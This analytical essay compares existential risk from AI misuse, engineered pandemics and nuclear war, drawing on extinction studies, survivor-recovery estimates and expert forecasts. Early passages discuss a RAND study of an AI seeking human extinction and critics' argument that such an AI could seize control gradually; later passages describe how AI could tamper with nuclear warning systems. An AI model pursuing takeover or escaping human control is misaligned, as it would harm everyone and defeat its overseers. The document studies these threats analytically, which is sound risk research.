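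Vermeer's study is about an AI that seeks extinction by itself, which is outside the definition of AI misuse. Some of the four requirements look different when a person is in charge. One of Esvelt's zealots would already have the objective, and could do physical work without controlling any robots. But a human attacker could catch the disease, and would lose electricity, transport and food along with everyone else. A small group would also have almost no means of finding and killing isolated survivors, so the disease would have to do all the killing. This limit, which Vermeer considers the most important for an AI, is even harder for a human misuser to overcome.

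The same population arithmetic applies here, as does the team's conclusion that extinction by any of the three routes is not plausible unless somebody intends it. Most people who might use AI to make a biological weapon want something that requires other people to be alive, such as money, territory or recognition, though they might still cause a global catastrophe.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon acknowledge that an attacker could use more than one method. A disease would need to kill a smaller share of people if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. Only a state, or an AI that had taken control of a state's arsenal, could deliberately carry out those nuclear strikes. A pandemic and a nuclear war could also coincide without a plan, if the pandemic led to the war or followed it. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that disease is more likely to contribute to extinction alongside other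 causes than to cause it alone, and that a nuclear war would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats.

Critics reply that an AI much more capable than any human might find a method that nobody at RAND considered, so the failure of three scenarios is weak evidence about others. They also argue that an AI would not need to kill everyone quickly. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take its time over whatever it did next.

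The first part of this reply is logically sound. Finding no workable plan among three is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when one of the three came close. But this gives no reason to think any particular unknown method would work, and it applies less to misuse, where a person has to choose the method, understand it well enough to ask for it, and carry it out. The second part matters more for AI systems that act against their users. It could apply to misuse if a government or group used AI to seize lasting power over the world. That would be an existential catastrophe of the third kind, a permanently bad order. It would not depend on how many people a pandemic could kill.

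### The warning about mirror bacteria

The limits described so far apply to diseases that spread between people and that immune systems can recognise. In 2024 a group of leading biologists warned about an organism to which those limits might not apply, and called for a halt to research aimed at creating it.

Amodei and Jacobsen worry about mirror life, such as a bacterium whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems and the microbes that eat bacteria work partly by recognising molecular shapes, so they might fail to stop it.

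In ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, Adamala and colleagues warn that such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. They say the bacteria could then spread as an invasive species and cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale. If they are right, avoiding other people would not be enough, because the bacteria would be in soil, water and animals. An island that closed its ports could still lose its crops. The disease would resemble the third kind of outbreak that Patel and colleagues consider, for which they could suggest only sealed shelters and suits. Such shelters could not produce food for billions of people.

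Each step is open to serious doubt. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the predictions rest on what biologists know about ordinary ones. Most of the food in nature has the ordinary form, so a mirror organism might find too little usable food to grow quickly or compete with other microbes. Immune systems have several kinds of defence, some of which might still work. Even an organism that caused terrible harm in some environments might not thrive in all of them.

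The case for a halt does not require settling these doubts. Before the first nuclear test, Teller and his colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate that the atmosphere would not catch fire. No comparable calculation exists for an organism loose in the world's ecosystems, and releasing one to find out would be the mistake the biologists want to prevent. A halt might mean losing useful knowledge or medicines, but a halt on whole organisms need not cover mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce by themselves.

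A halt to research on making mirror bacteria also works only if nearly everyone keeps to it, and a person who wanted to destroy humanity would ignore it. But that person would still need knowledge that no one has yet. As long as biologists do not work out how to make a mirror bacterium, AI systems have no published method to explain to a novice, a protection that does not exist for known diseases.

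## Whether survivors could rebuild

A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave some people alive, so whether either was existential would depend mostly on whether the survivors could keep the species going and their descendants could rebuild industry and science. A few thousand farmers and their descendants could survive for thousands of years without ever making steel or electricity, but if humanity never achieved more than that again, it would have lost most of its future.

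### How few people are enough

Biologists define the minimum viable population as the smallest one likely to last. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez, who studies global catastrophes, puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. Wiblin and Harris give a figure of 300 in their 2021 interview with her, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Some more cautious researchers count humanity as extinct below 5,000 people.

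The estimates vary partly because they allow for different dangers. A common rule in conservation biology asks for 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. In a population with N breeding members, the share of the original variety that remains after t generations is roughly

(1 − 1/(2N))^t.

After ten generations, a group with ten breeding people would have kept about 60% of its genetic diversity, a group with 50 would have kept 90%, and a group with 500 would have kept 99%. The whole group has to be larger than the number of breeding people, because it includes children, older people and adults who never have children. It has to be larger still to survive a drought, an epidemic or a few bad harvests.

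A population that falls below the minimum may still survive. Rodriguez points out that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly. If a population of 300 doubled every century, it would reach about ten billion after 2,500 years.

Survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, Rodriguez calculates that each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Her calculation leaves out mountains and oceans, but she expects people to gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and to signal with fires or radios. The bands might stay too small if they avoided one another for a generation, perhaps because they feared infection.

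### Three levels of loss

Rodriguez asks how likely humanity would be to die out within about a generation if civilisation collapsed after each of three catastrophes. She assumes a starting population of eight billion.

| Share killed at first | Other damage | Survivors at first | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to buildings, machines or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
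| 99.99% | Wrecked infrastructure and a temporary change of climate | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

The number of survivors would keep falling after the catastrophe. People could live for a while on what was left in shops and warehouses, but with billions alive those supplies would last only several months to a year. If civilisation collapsed after a pandemic that killed half the world, Rodriguez expects that violent competition for supplies would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. With only 800,000 survivors, the stored grain could in theory feed everyone for centuries, but it would spoil before they could eat it all.

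She is optimistic mainly because the survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose the 800,000 people form 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 90% chance of dying out and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.9^80, or about one in 5,000. If each has a 99% chance, it rises to 45%.

As with communities hiding from a pandemic, the groups could all fail for the same reason, such as a nuclear winter that damaged harvests everywhere. Rodriguez acknowledges this. If there were a 10% chance of conditions that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. The calculation is good evidence against extinction through a series of local misfortunes, but little evidence against extinction from a cause that reaches everyone.

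Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She calls her work a first step and says she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions, so her ranking of the three cases is easier to trust than her estimate of when survival becomes unlikely.

### Reasons to expect recovery

Even if survivors lost modern farming, they would still have domesticated crops and animals, so they would not have to invent agriculture again. People in several parts of the world began farming independently, all within about 5,000 years, after the last ice age ended 11,700 years ago. Today, between one and two billion people live by small-scale farming. Rodriguez assumes that if half of humanity died and civilisation collapsed, at least a tenth of the remaining small farmers could carry on, which would be more than 50 million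 people.

It is harder to say whether industry would return. Rodriguez discusses this in a separate draft from 2019 and 2020. She posted it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. Survivors would have finished goods to use and copy. For example, inventors needed 200 to 300 years to perfect the precise metal screw, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned workshop. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap. In the 1980s, a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

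Books would preserve much of the theory. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 700,000 in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. About 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Survivors who knew that germs cause disease could purify water and treat dehydration with sugar and salt, so they would probably live longer than people did before the Industrial Revolution.

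Past societies have also recovered from terrible losses, which is partly why the philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of his chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World, Europe's population returned to its earlier level about two centuries after the Black Death, which did little to hold back technology or the economy. Hiroshima had some trains and working water pumps within days of the bombing, and its population recovered within a decade.

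Hiroshima is weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide collapse, because the rest of Japan could send food, materials and workers. Europe after the Black Death is a better comparison, although the plague spared some regions and left harvests, tools and governments largely in place. The city of Rome took about 1,500 years to recover from its sharp decline in the fifth century, and did not pass its ancient peak of a million inhabitants until the 1930s.

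### How long industry might take to return

Industrialisation has happened independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close. If they are right, survivors might need only time and a growing population. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. The question is hard to settle because other countries could copy Britain once it had industrialised.

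Rodriguez's best guess is that if history ran again, industry would start an average of 10,000 years after farming. Her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be than the first farmers.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
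| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. This reduces her best guess for the average recovery time to between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess to between 1,000 and 33,000 years.

Most of this speed comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the range is about 0.5 to 9, so survivors could take nearly twice as long as people did the first time. Habits such as testing ideas by experiment might well survive in books, but courts, markets and universities need people to run them.

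To estimate whether industry would return before some natural disaster ended the species, she in effect treats recovery as a race. If recovery takes T years on average, natural extinction takes L years on average, and each has a constant chance of happening in any year, the chance that recovery comes first is

L / (L + T).

The length of time that humans and their close relatives have existed suggests that L is at least 870,000 years. If T is 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is then 97%. Counting only our own species lowers the minimum for L to about 14,000 years and the chance of recovery to 32%. Rodriguez prefers the higher estimate of L. But both estimates include only natural dangers, and survivors would also face danger from one another and from any remaining weapons.

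### Reasons to doubt it

Britain industrialised with easily reached coal, much of which is now gone. According to A Happier World, if 99% of humanity died, the 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise again without accessible coal, because they might be unable to make modern renewable energy equipment at first. It argues that leaving coal in the ground would therefore be good climate policy and would also keep some available for survivors in case of a collapse.

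Rodriguez is less worried about a single collapse. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal from wood could also replace some coal. But the mine uses enormous machines, and after a nuclear war it could be on the other side of the world from most of the survivors. Making charcoal also takes a lot of land.

Metals are less of a problem than fuel, because industry has already mined vast amounts that survivors could melt down. Sulphur and natural rubber would be harder to get. Most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits is gone, and natural rubber grows only in the tropics, so many regions would need long-distance trade to make tyres. Rodriguez thinks civilisation might have the resources to recover once or a few times, but is much less sure that it could recover many times.

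Skills can disappear even when examples of the work remain. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures after the fall of Rome and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. People on one island in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. Rodriguez cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation that most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small population has fewer exceptional learners to make up for it.

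Books only partly solve this, because written instructions leave out much of the practical skill. In Hong's trial, few novices completed laboratory tasks even with the internet or AI to help them. Anyone who argues that AI cannot turn novices into weapon-makers because they lack tacit knowledge should also doubt that survivors could quickly rebuild a chemical industry from a library, although the survivors would have generations in which to practise.

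Survivors would also need enough peace to practise their skills. After ordinary disasters, people tend to cooperate more than they loot, but they usually expect help to arrive. Rodriguez expects fighting to die down once the remaining supplies could support everyone left, because further attacks would then be more dangerous than sharing. That reasoning makes sense for people who want only to survive, but wars over territory, revenge or religion could last much longer. Farmers who expect raids also have little reason to invest in a mill or a forge.

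Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since she wrote the draft, mainly because of lasting climate change. Global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. A nuclear winter would temporarily offset this warming but would not remove its cause.

Rebuilding after a global collapse has no close precedent. A Happier World says no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, and in past collapses other societies kept their farms, skills and trade. Haydn Belfield studied the question in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). Commenting on A Happier World's summary of MacAskill, he wrote that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but nobody can rule it out, which is a fair reading of the evidence. Lewis-Jones,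 in *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, warns that a nuclear war could both end civilisation and prevent its recovery, but does not explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding.

### What each catastrophe leaves standing

A nuclear war and a pandemic could kill the same number of people and leave the survivors in very different conditions.

| | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Destroyed in and around targets | Intact, but decaying without maintenance |
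| Harvests | Possibly poor for a decade | Normal where enough people can work |
| Places spared | Regions far from the targets and less affected by the cold | Places that keep the disease out |
| Skilled people | Heaviest losses in the countries at war | Losses in almost every country |
| Later dangers | Cold, fallout and further fighting | New outbreaks and fear of contact |

If civilisation survived, the pandemic would leave people more resources for rebuilding than a nuclear war would. A reader of Rodriguez's essay argued that a disease that killed half of humanity would not cause a collapse, because it would also halve the need for food and double the stores for each survivor. Survivors could limit farming to the best land and pumping to the best oil wells. Farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy, so many other workers could take over essential jobs.

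This is persuasive if the survivors are willing to work, but Esvelt warns that fear could keep them at home. One expert told Rodriguez that some of his colleagues expect the economy to collapse if 40% of people die or stop working, though she could not find a written source for this. The world has about 440 civilian nuclear reactors, and some need backup generators to keep their fuel cool if the power fails. If nobody maintained those generators, a pandemic could contaminate land with radioactive material without anyone firing a weapon.

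Rebuilding also depends on how many people with each specialised skill survive. If 10,000 people know how to do a job and a disease kills 90% of humanity at random, about 1,000 of them survive. If it kills 99.99%, only one survives on average, and that person may be on a different continent from the equipment. Keeping power stations and factories running would then be almost impossible, even if every machine was in perfect condition.

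A nuclear war would destroy many more machines and buildings than a pandemic but might spare whole societies. Suppose each kills 80% of humanity. If the pandemic strikes evenly, every country loses four-fifths of its doctors, engineers and farmers. Famine after a nuclear war might kill nearly everyone in some countries and few people in others, which would keep their governments, schools and workshops. Survivors in a few working societies could rebuild faster than the same number scattered across every country. The pandemic would leave machines intact, but that advantage is lost if it also destroys the organisations that use them.

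### Islands as refuges

New Zealand and Australia are the usual examples of societies that might survive intact. In a 2022 briefing for the PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson calculate that New Zealand's dairy exports alone contain more food energy than its population needs. They cite an estimate that its main crops could fall by about 60% in the worst nuclear winter. If total food production fell that far, the country might still feed itself, because it normally exports so much.

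However, its farms depend on imported fuel, fertiliser and machine parts, and its dairy industry imports animal feed. Boyd and Wilson suggest making biodiesel for farm machinery, using more electric vehicles and producing more fertiliser at home. They also want a plan for distributing food that the country would normally export. Boyd and Wilson call for more detailed regional studies because the famine models extrapolate from rough national figures.

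The sea protects an island from a pandemic only if the island closes its ports in time, as American Samoa did in 1918. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 out for long periods, although Boyd and Wilson say the country had been very unprepared a month earlier. During a nuclear winter, New Zealand would instead want ships to keep coming, because they might bring fuel and spare parts. Stores of fuel, parts and medicine would help in either catastrophe.

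New Zealand and Australia together have more than 30 million people, tens of thousands of times the minimum viable population. They have universities, mines and engineers, but they import much of their advanced machinery and electronics. They might lose some modern industries for decades without losing the knowledge to rebuild them. But Rodriguez thinks a single disaster or another war could kill everyone if all the survivors lived in a small area, so several refuges far apart would be much safer.

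### Later disasters and lasting tyranny

A catastrophe could also destroy humanity's future indirectly. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* suggests that after a nuclear war, society might be more vulnerable to a severe pandemic, or dangerous warlords might acquire powerful weapons.

Wars and leftover weapons could make survivors less likely to recover before they go extinct. Suppose recovery takes 1,000 years on average. If survivors faced only natural dangers, and these would end humanity in 870,000 years on average, the chance of recovery would be 99.9%. If wars and leftover weapons cut that average to 4,000 years, the chance would be 80%. Nobody knows the right figure, but human dangers could easily matter more than natural ones.

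A nuclear war might also reduce other existential risks, because people might be more careful afterwards and slower technological progress might give them more time to deal with new threats. 80,000 Hours therefore finds the overall effect on these risks unclear. It guesses that humanity is no more likely to lose its future through an increase in these risks than through the war itself.

Survivors could also rebuild industry without restoring political freedom. Belfield considers the ethical and political systems of a recovered world a more important question than whether it recovers. 80,000 Hours notes that governments' emergency plans tend to be less democratic than their normal rules, and that a war might shift power towards authoritarian states. A pandemic could also reduce freedom if governments kept emergency powers over movement and surveillance after it ended.

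A tyranny that arose among the survivors would be existential only if it were permanent. Most dictatorships end, and survivors with poor communications would struggle to control one continent, let alone the world. The danger would be greater if one state kept its industry intact while its rivals were in ruins. 80,000 Hours mentions that advanced AI might make a society's values permanent, though it considers such lasting control very unlikely.

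### Where to draw the line

If every indirect effect counts, almost any disaster could seem existential. A recession, for example, might bring to power an aggressive leader who starts a war that ends civilisation. Rodriguez avoids this problem by asking only about extinction within about a generation, but this limit leaves out the possibility that survivors live on for thousands of years and never recover.

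Greaves's definition provides a better limit because it depends on how much of the future's expected value an event would destroy. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if it goes well and nothing otherwise, and that it now has an 80% chance of going well, so its expected value is 80. If a nuclear war made the world more fragile and lowered that chance to 70%, it would destroy 10 of the 80, or 12.5%. Even with the more lenient threshold of 50%, the war would be existential only if it lowered the chance below 40%. A recession that lowered the chance to 79.9% would destroy only 0.125% of the expected value.

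Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes existential catastrophe more likely. The war in this example would be one. Preventing it would still matter a great deal, because it would do as much expected damage to the future as a one-in-eight chance of immediate extinction.

Indirect effects should count only when there is some reason to expect them to do more harm than good. Such a reason is easier to give when a war leaves weapons with rival warlords than when the claim is only that history would have gone differently. It is also easy to count the same loss twice. If a nuclear war weakened the world and a pandemic then killed the survivors, preventing either one might have saved humanity, so counting the full loss under both risks would overstate the total.

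## How likelihood changes the comparison

A catastrophe can be terrible and still be a small risk if it is very unlikely. Ranking two dangers therefore requires estimating both how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Even people who agree on these estimates can rank the dangers differently, because the one that would kill more people on average may be less likely to kill everyone.

### How a ranking can reverse

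The table compares two invented risks. The numbers are not estimates for nuclear war or AI misuse.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if humanity survives | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Share of cases that end in extinction | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected deaths per year, short of extinction | 10 million | 3 million |
| Chance of extinction per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

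Expected deaths per year are the yearly chance of the event multiplied by its death toll. The yearly chance of extinction is the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the share of cases in which everyone dies. A has more than three times the expected deaths of B, but B is five times as likely to cause human extinction.

The order can also reverse at death tolls well short of extinction, so calling one risk "bigger" means little without a threshold. A is ten times as likely as B to kill at least one billion people, but B is 100 times as likely as A to kill at least two billion, because A kills that many only in the rare cases where it kills everyone.

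Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, but including those deaths adds only about 80,000 to A's yearly toll and 410,000 to B's, so A's toll is still higher. B is the worse risk overall only if extinction counts as a loss of more than about 180 billion lives, 22 times the number of people now alive. The loss can't be that large if only present people count, but Bostrom's rough estimate of 10^16 future lives is more than 50,000 times the threshold.

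Changing the severity of a risk may also change its likelihood. Scouras points out that nuclear deterrence depends on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons could escalate to a full-scale war, so smaller arsenals might make war more likely. Suppose a treaty halved A's death toll and removed any chance of extinction, but tripled the chance that A happened. Expected deaths would still rise from 10 million to 15 million a year. Scouras claims only that we often don't know whether the overall effect of real arms cuts would be good or bad.

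### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

Real surveys contain similar reversals. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of people at the Oxford conference from which Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 2% figure. The median participant thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as nuclear war to kill at least a million people by 2100 (60% against 30%), but that nuclear war was twice as likely to kill at least a billion (10% against 5%) and 20 times as likely to cause extinction (1% against 0.05%).

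Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey thought nuclear war and an engineered pandemic were equally likely to kill a million people, and equally likely to kill a billion, but they thought the pandemic was more likely to cause extinction. The two researchers advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also asked about all nuclear wars together but only the single worst engineered pandemic, so the two questions did not quite match.

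In *The Precipice*, Ord gives his own judgement of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century: 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. By these estimates, engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely to cause one. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Ord's caveat that such figures show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a more structured attempt. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The tournament's figures in the table are group medians.

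| Estimate | Outcome | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey (2008), by 2100 | At least 1 million dead | 30% | 30% |
| Oxford survey (2008), by 2100 | At least 1 billion dead | 10% | 10% |
| Oxford survey (2008), by 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 2% |
| Ord (2020), next century | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| XPT superforecasters (2022), by 2100 | Catastrophe | 4% | 0.8% |
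| XPT superforecasters (2022), by 2100 | Extinction | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| XPT biorisk experts (2022), by 2100 | Catastrophe | – | 3% |
| XPT biorisk experts (2022), by 2100 | Extinction | – | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters rank the two dangers in opposite orders, yet they nearly agree about nuclear war (0.1% and 0.074%). Their disagreement is almost entirely about engineered pandemics, where Ord's figure is over 300 times as high. Some of this gap could be because he also counts collapse without recovery, but that should have raised his nuclear war figure too.

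The biorisk experts also differed from the superforecasters much more about extinction than about catastrophe. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts thought a catastrophe from engineered pathogens nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction 100 times as likely. If we divide each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply that roughly one such catastrophe in 80 would lead to extinction, and the experts' figures imply roughly one in three. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what would happen after a disease had killed more than 800 million people.

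On that question, the evidence about isolated communities and natural resistance fits the superforecasters' view better than the experts'. The experts would need a reason to think a disease able to kill a tenth of humanity would so often go on to kill nearly everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards an existential outcome does not automatically support the whole path.

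The biorisk experts' figures for engineered pathogens are not directly comparable with the superforecasters' figures for nuclear war. Comparing them would make nuclear war slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe (4% against 3%) and an engineered pathogen nearly 14 times as likely to cause extinction, but the specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of some catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Participants also answered the questions about engineered pathogens only before and after the main tournament, so they did not debate them as they did the nuclear ones.

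### Newer forecasts about AI

None of these figures measures AI misuse on its own. An accidental release of an engineered pathogen would count, as would an attack by someone who never used AI. The XPT ended a month before the public release of ChatGPT, so its forecasters could not consider most of the evidence now available about what chatbots can do.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, and a 12% chance if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

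That 21% is more than five times as high as any XPT figure in the table, although it covers a much shorter period. The main reason is probably its lower threshold. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths as catastrophic, whereas the XPT required about 800 million. They also count financial losses of more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Bostrom and Cirkovic's markers for a global catastrophe are higher, at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. The 21% covers malware and autonomous weapons as well as biological weapons, so it is not an estimate for AI-enabled pandemics alone.

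The method may also push the figure up. The figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the XPT's figures are medians. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that their experts have no track record as forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In the study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

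A fivefold rise would be alarming, but 100,000 deaths from an epidemic is a hundredth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's ten million and fewer than the Hiroshima bomb caused. The forecast is therefore good evidence that experts expect AI to make serious attacks more likely, but not that they expect those attacks to be as deadly as a nuclear war.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model instead of a survey. It combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly chance that a lone attacker caused an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the study equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If that figure counts only the deaths added by AI, the average epidemic in the model kills about two million people. Hong's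 trial gave no sign that AI had increased novices' success by ten percentage points, though newer AI models may help them more.

These yearly chances are close to one estimate for nuclear weapons. Scouras cites Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons. If both estimates are roughly right, someone is about as likely to cause a large epidemic as to use a nuclear weapon in such a crisis. The ranking would then depend on how far each event usually spreads, which neither estimate measures.

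### Why the numbers deserve caution

Experts have disagreed widely about the chance of a nuclear attack. In 2005, the office of US senator Richard Lugar published a survey that asked how likely an attack involving a nuclear explosion was somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0% to 100%. The most common range, 1% to 9%, drew only 18 answers, and there was another peak at 50% to 59%. Scouras criticizes the survey for doing nothing to control for bias and not recording the reasons for the answers, so nobody can tell whether the respondents disagreed about facts or understood the question differently.

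No such attack took place in those ten years, so anyone who answered 100% was wrong. But this is only weak evidence for an answer of 5% over one of 30%, because both answers implied that an attack probably wouldn't happen.

Direct experience of a crisis does not guarantee a reliable estimate of the risk either. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba had been between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100. When they made these estimates, neither man knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to launching a nuclear torpedo.

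A prediction is easier to test if it gives a high chance of something happening soon. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20% a year. If the chance had stayed at 20%, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 1.4%. His estimate was therefore almost certainly too high, at least for most of that period.

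Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in this way. Humanity's survival to 2100 would fit a 1% forecast almost as well as a 0.01% forecast, and nobody would be left to check the forecast after an extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes that experts have no comparable extinctions to learn from, because humans are so different from other species.

Researchers have instead looked at whether people who forecast ordinary events well tend to agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and a person's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The superforecasters' good record on other questions is therefore a weak reason to prefer their 0.01%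 to the experts' 1%.

The superforecasters did underestimate AI progress, an error that bears on AI misuse. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across four tests of AI progress, they gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, while the specialists gave them 24.6%. If the superforecasters also underestimated how soon AI would help with biology, their figures for engineered pandemics may be too low. The error matters more for their estimate of catastrophe than of extinction, because rapid AI progress in mathematics doesn't mean that a disease would reach the last isolated communities.

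*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Participants in the Oxford survey also gave molecular nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, five times the figure for nuclear war, though nobody has built such weapons. Expert opinion may partly reflect which technologies seem most frightening at the time.

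The estimates still help identify where people disagree. A conclusion that depends on a particular number is much less reliable than one that holds whether the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic is 0.01% or 1%.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

AI could help start a nuclear war, and a comparison that treats AI misuse and nuclear war as separate risks leaves this out. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. They consider these uses more dangerous than swarms of armed drones, which they think are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future because of the cost of making enough of them.

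AI could change how much time leaders have to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack is real. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and leaders would have only part of that time to decide. Armed forces could use AI to analyse warnings faster, which might give leaders more time to think. But if each side expected AI to help the other plan and act faster, both might feel pressure to decide sooner. Officials with only a few minutes might also accept a machine's conclusion without checking it.

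An attack on a warning system could be dangerous even if the attacker did not want a nuclear war. AI could help a hostile state or group break into computers that detect missiles or carry messages between commanders. False data could make a government think an attack had begun. A government that suddenly lost its warning data might also fear that an enemy had disabled the system to prepare for a strike.

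Maas and colleagues observe that automated parts and fail-safe systems can increase the overall risk, because they make a system more complex and harder to understand, and because operators may trust them too much. But better analysis could help officials recognise a false alarm. The six routes are hypothetical, and there are no data on whether AI has raised or lowered the chance of nuclear war, or by how much.

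Even a tiny effect could matter a great deal. If a war would kill one billion people, raising its yearly probability by one in 100,000 would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. The bioterrorism model produces the same figure only if AI greatly improves novices' skills. Raising the yearly probability of war by 0.1 percentage points would add a million expected deaths.

Only some of this risk would come from AI misuse. If somebody used AI to attack a warning system and this led to war, the war would count under both AI misuse and nuclear weapons. An error in a government's own warning software would be an accident. Better protection for warning systems would help in both cases.

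### What depends on the word "existential"

ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes a one-sentence open letter that many leading technologists signed in 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The letter mentions extinction only in connection with AI, so a signatory could consistently believe that nuclear war would leave many survivors. It says that all three risks deserve high priority, but it doesn't claim that they are equally likely or equally deadly.

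The letter is also weak evidence about AI misuse, because it does not specify how AI would cause extinction. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the scenario that people discuss most and link most directly to extinction is the loss of control over a highly capable system. Someone could sign the letter because of that scenario and still expect misuse to kill millions at most.

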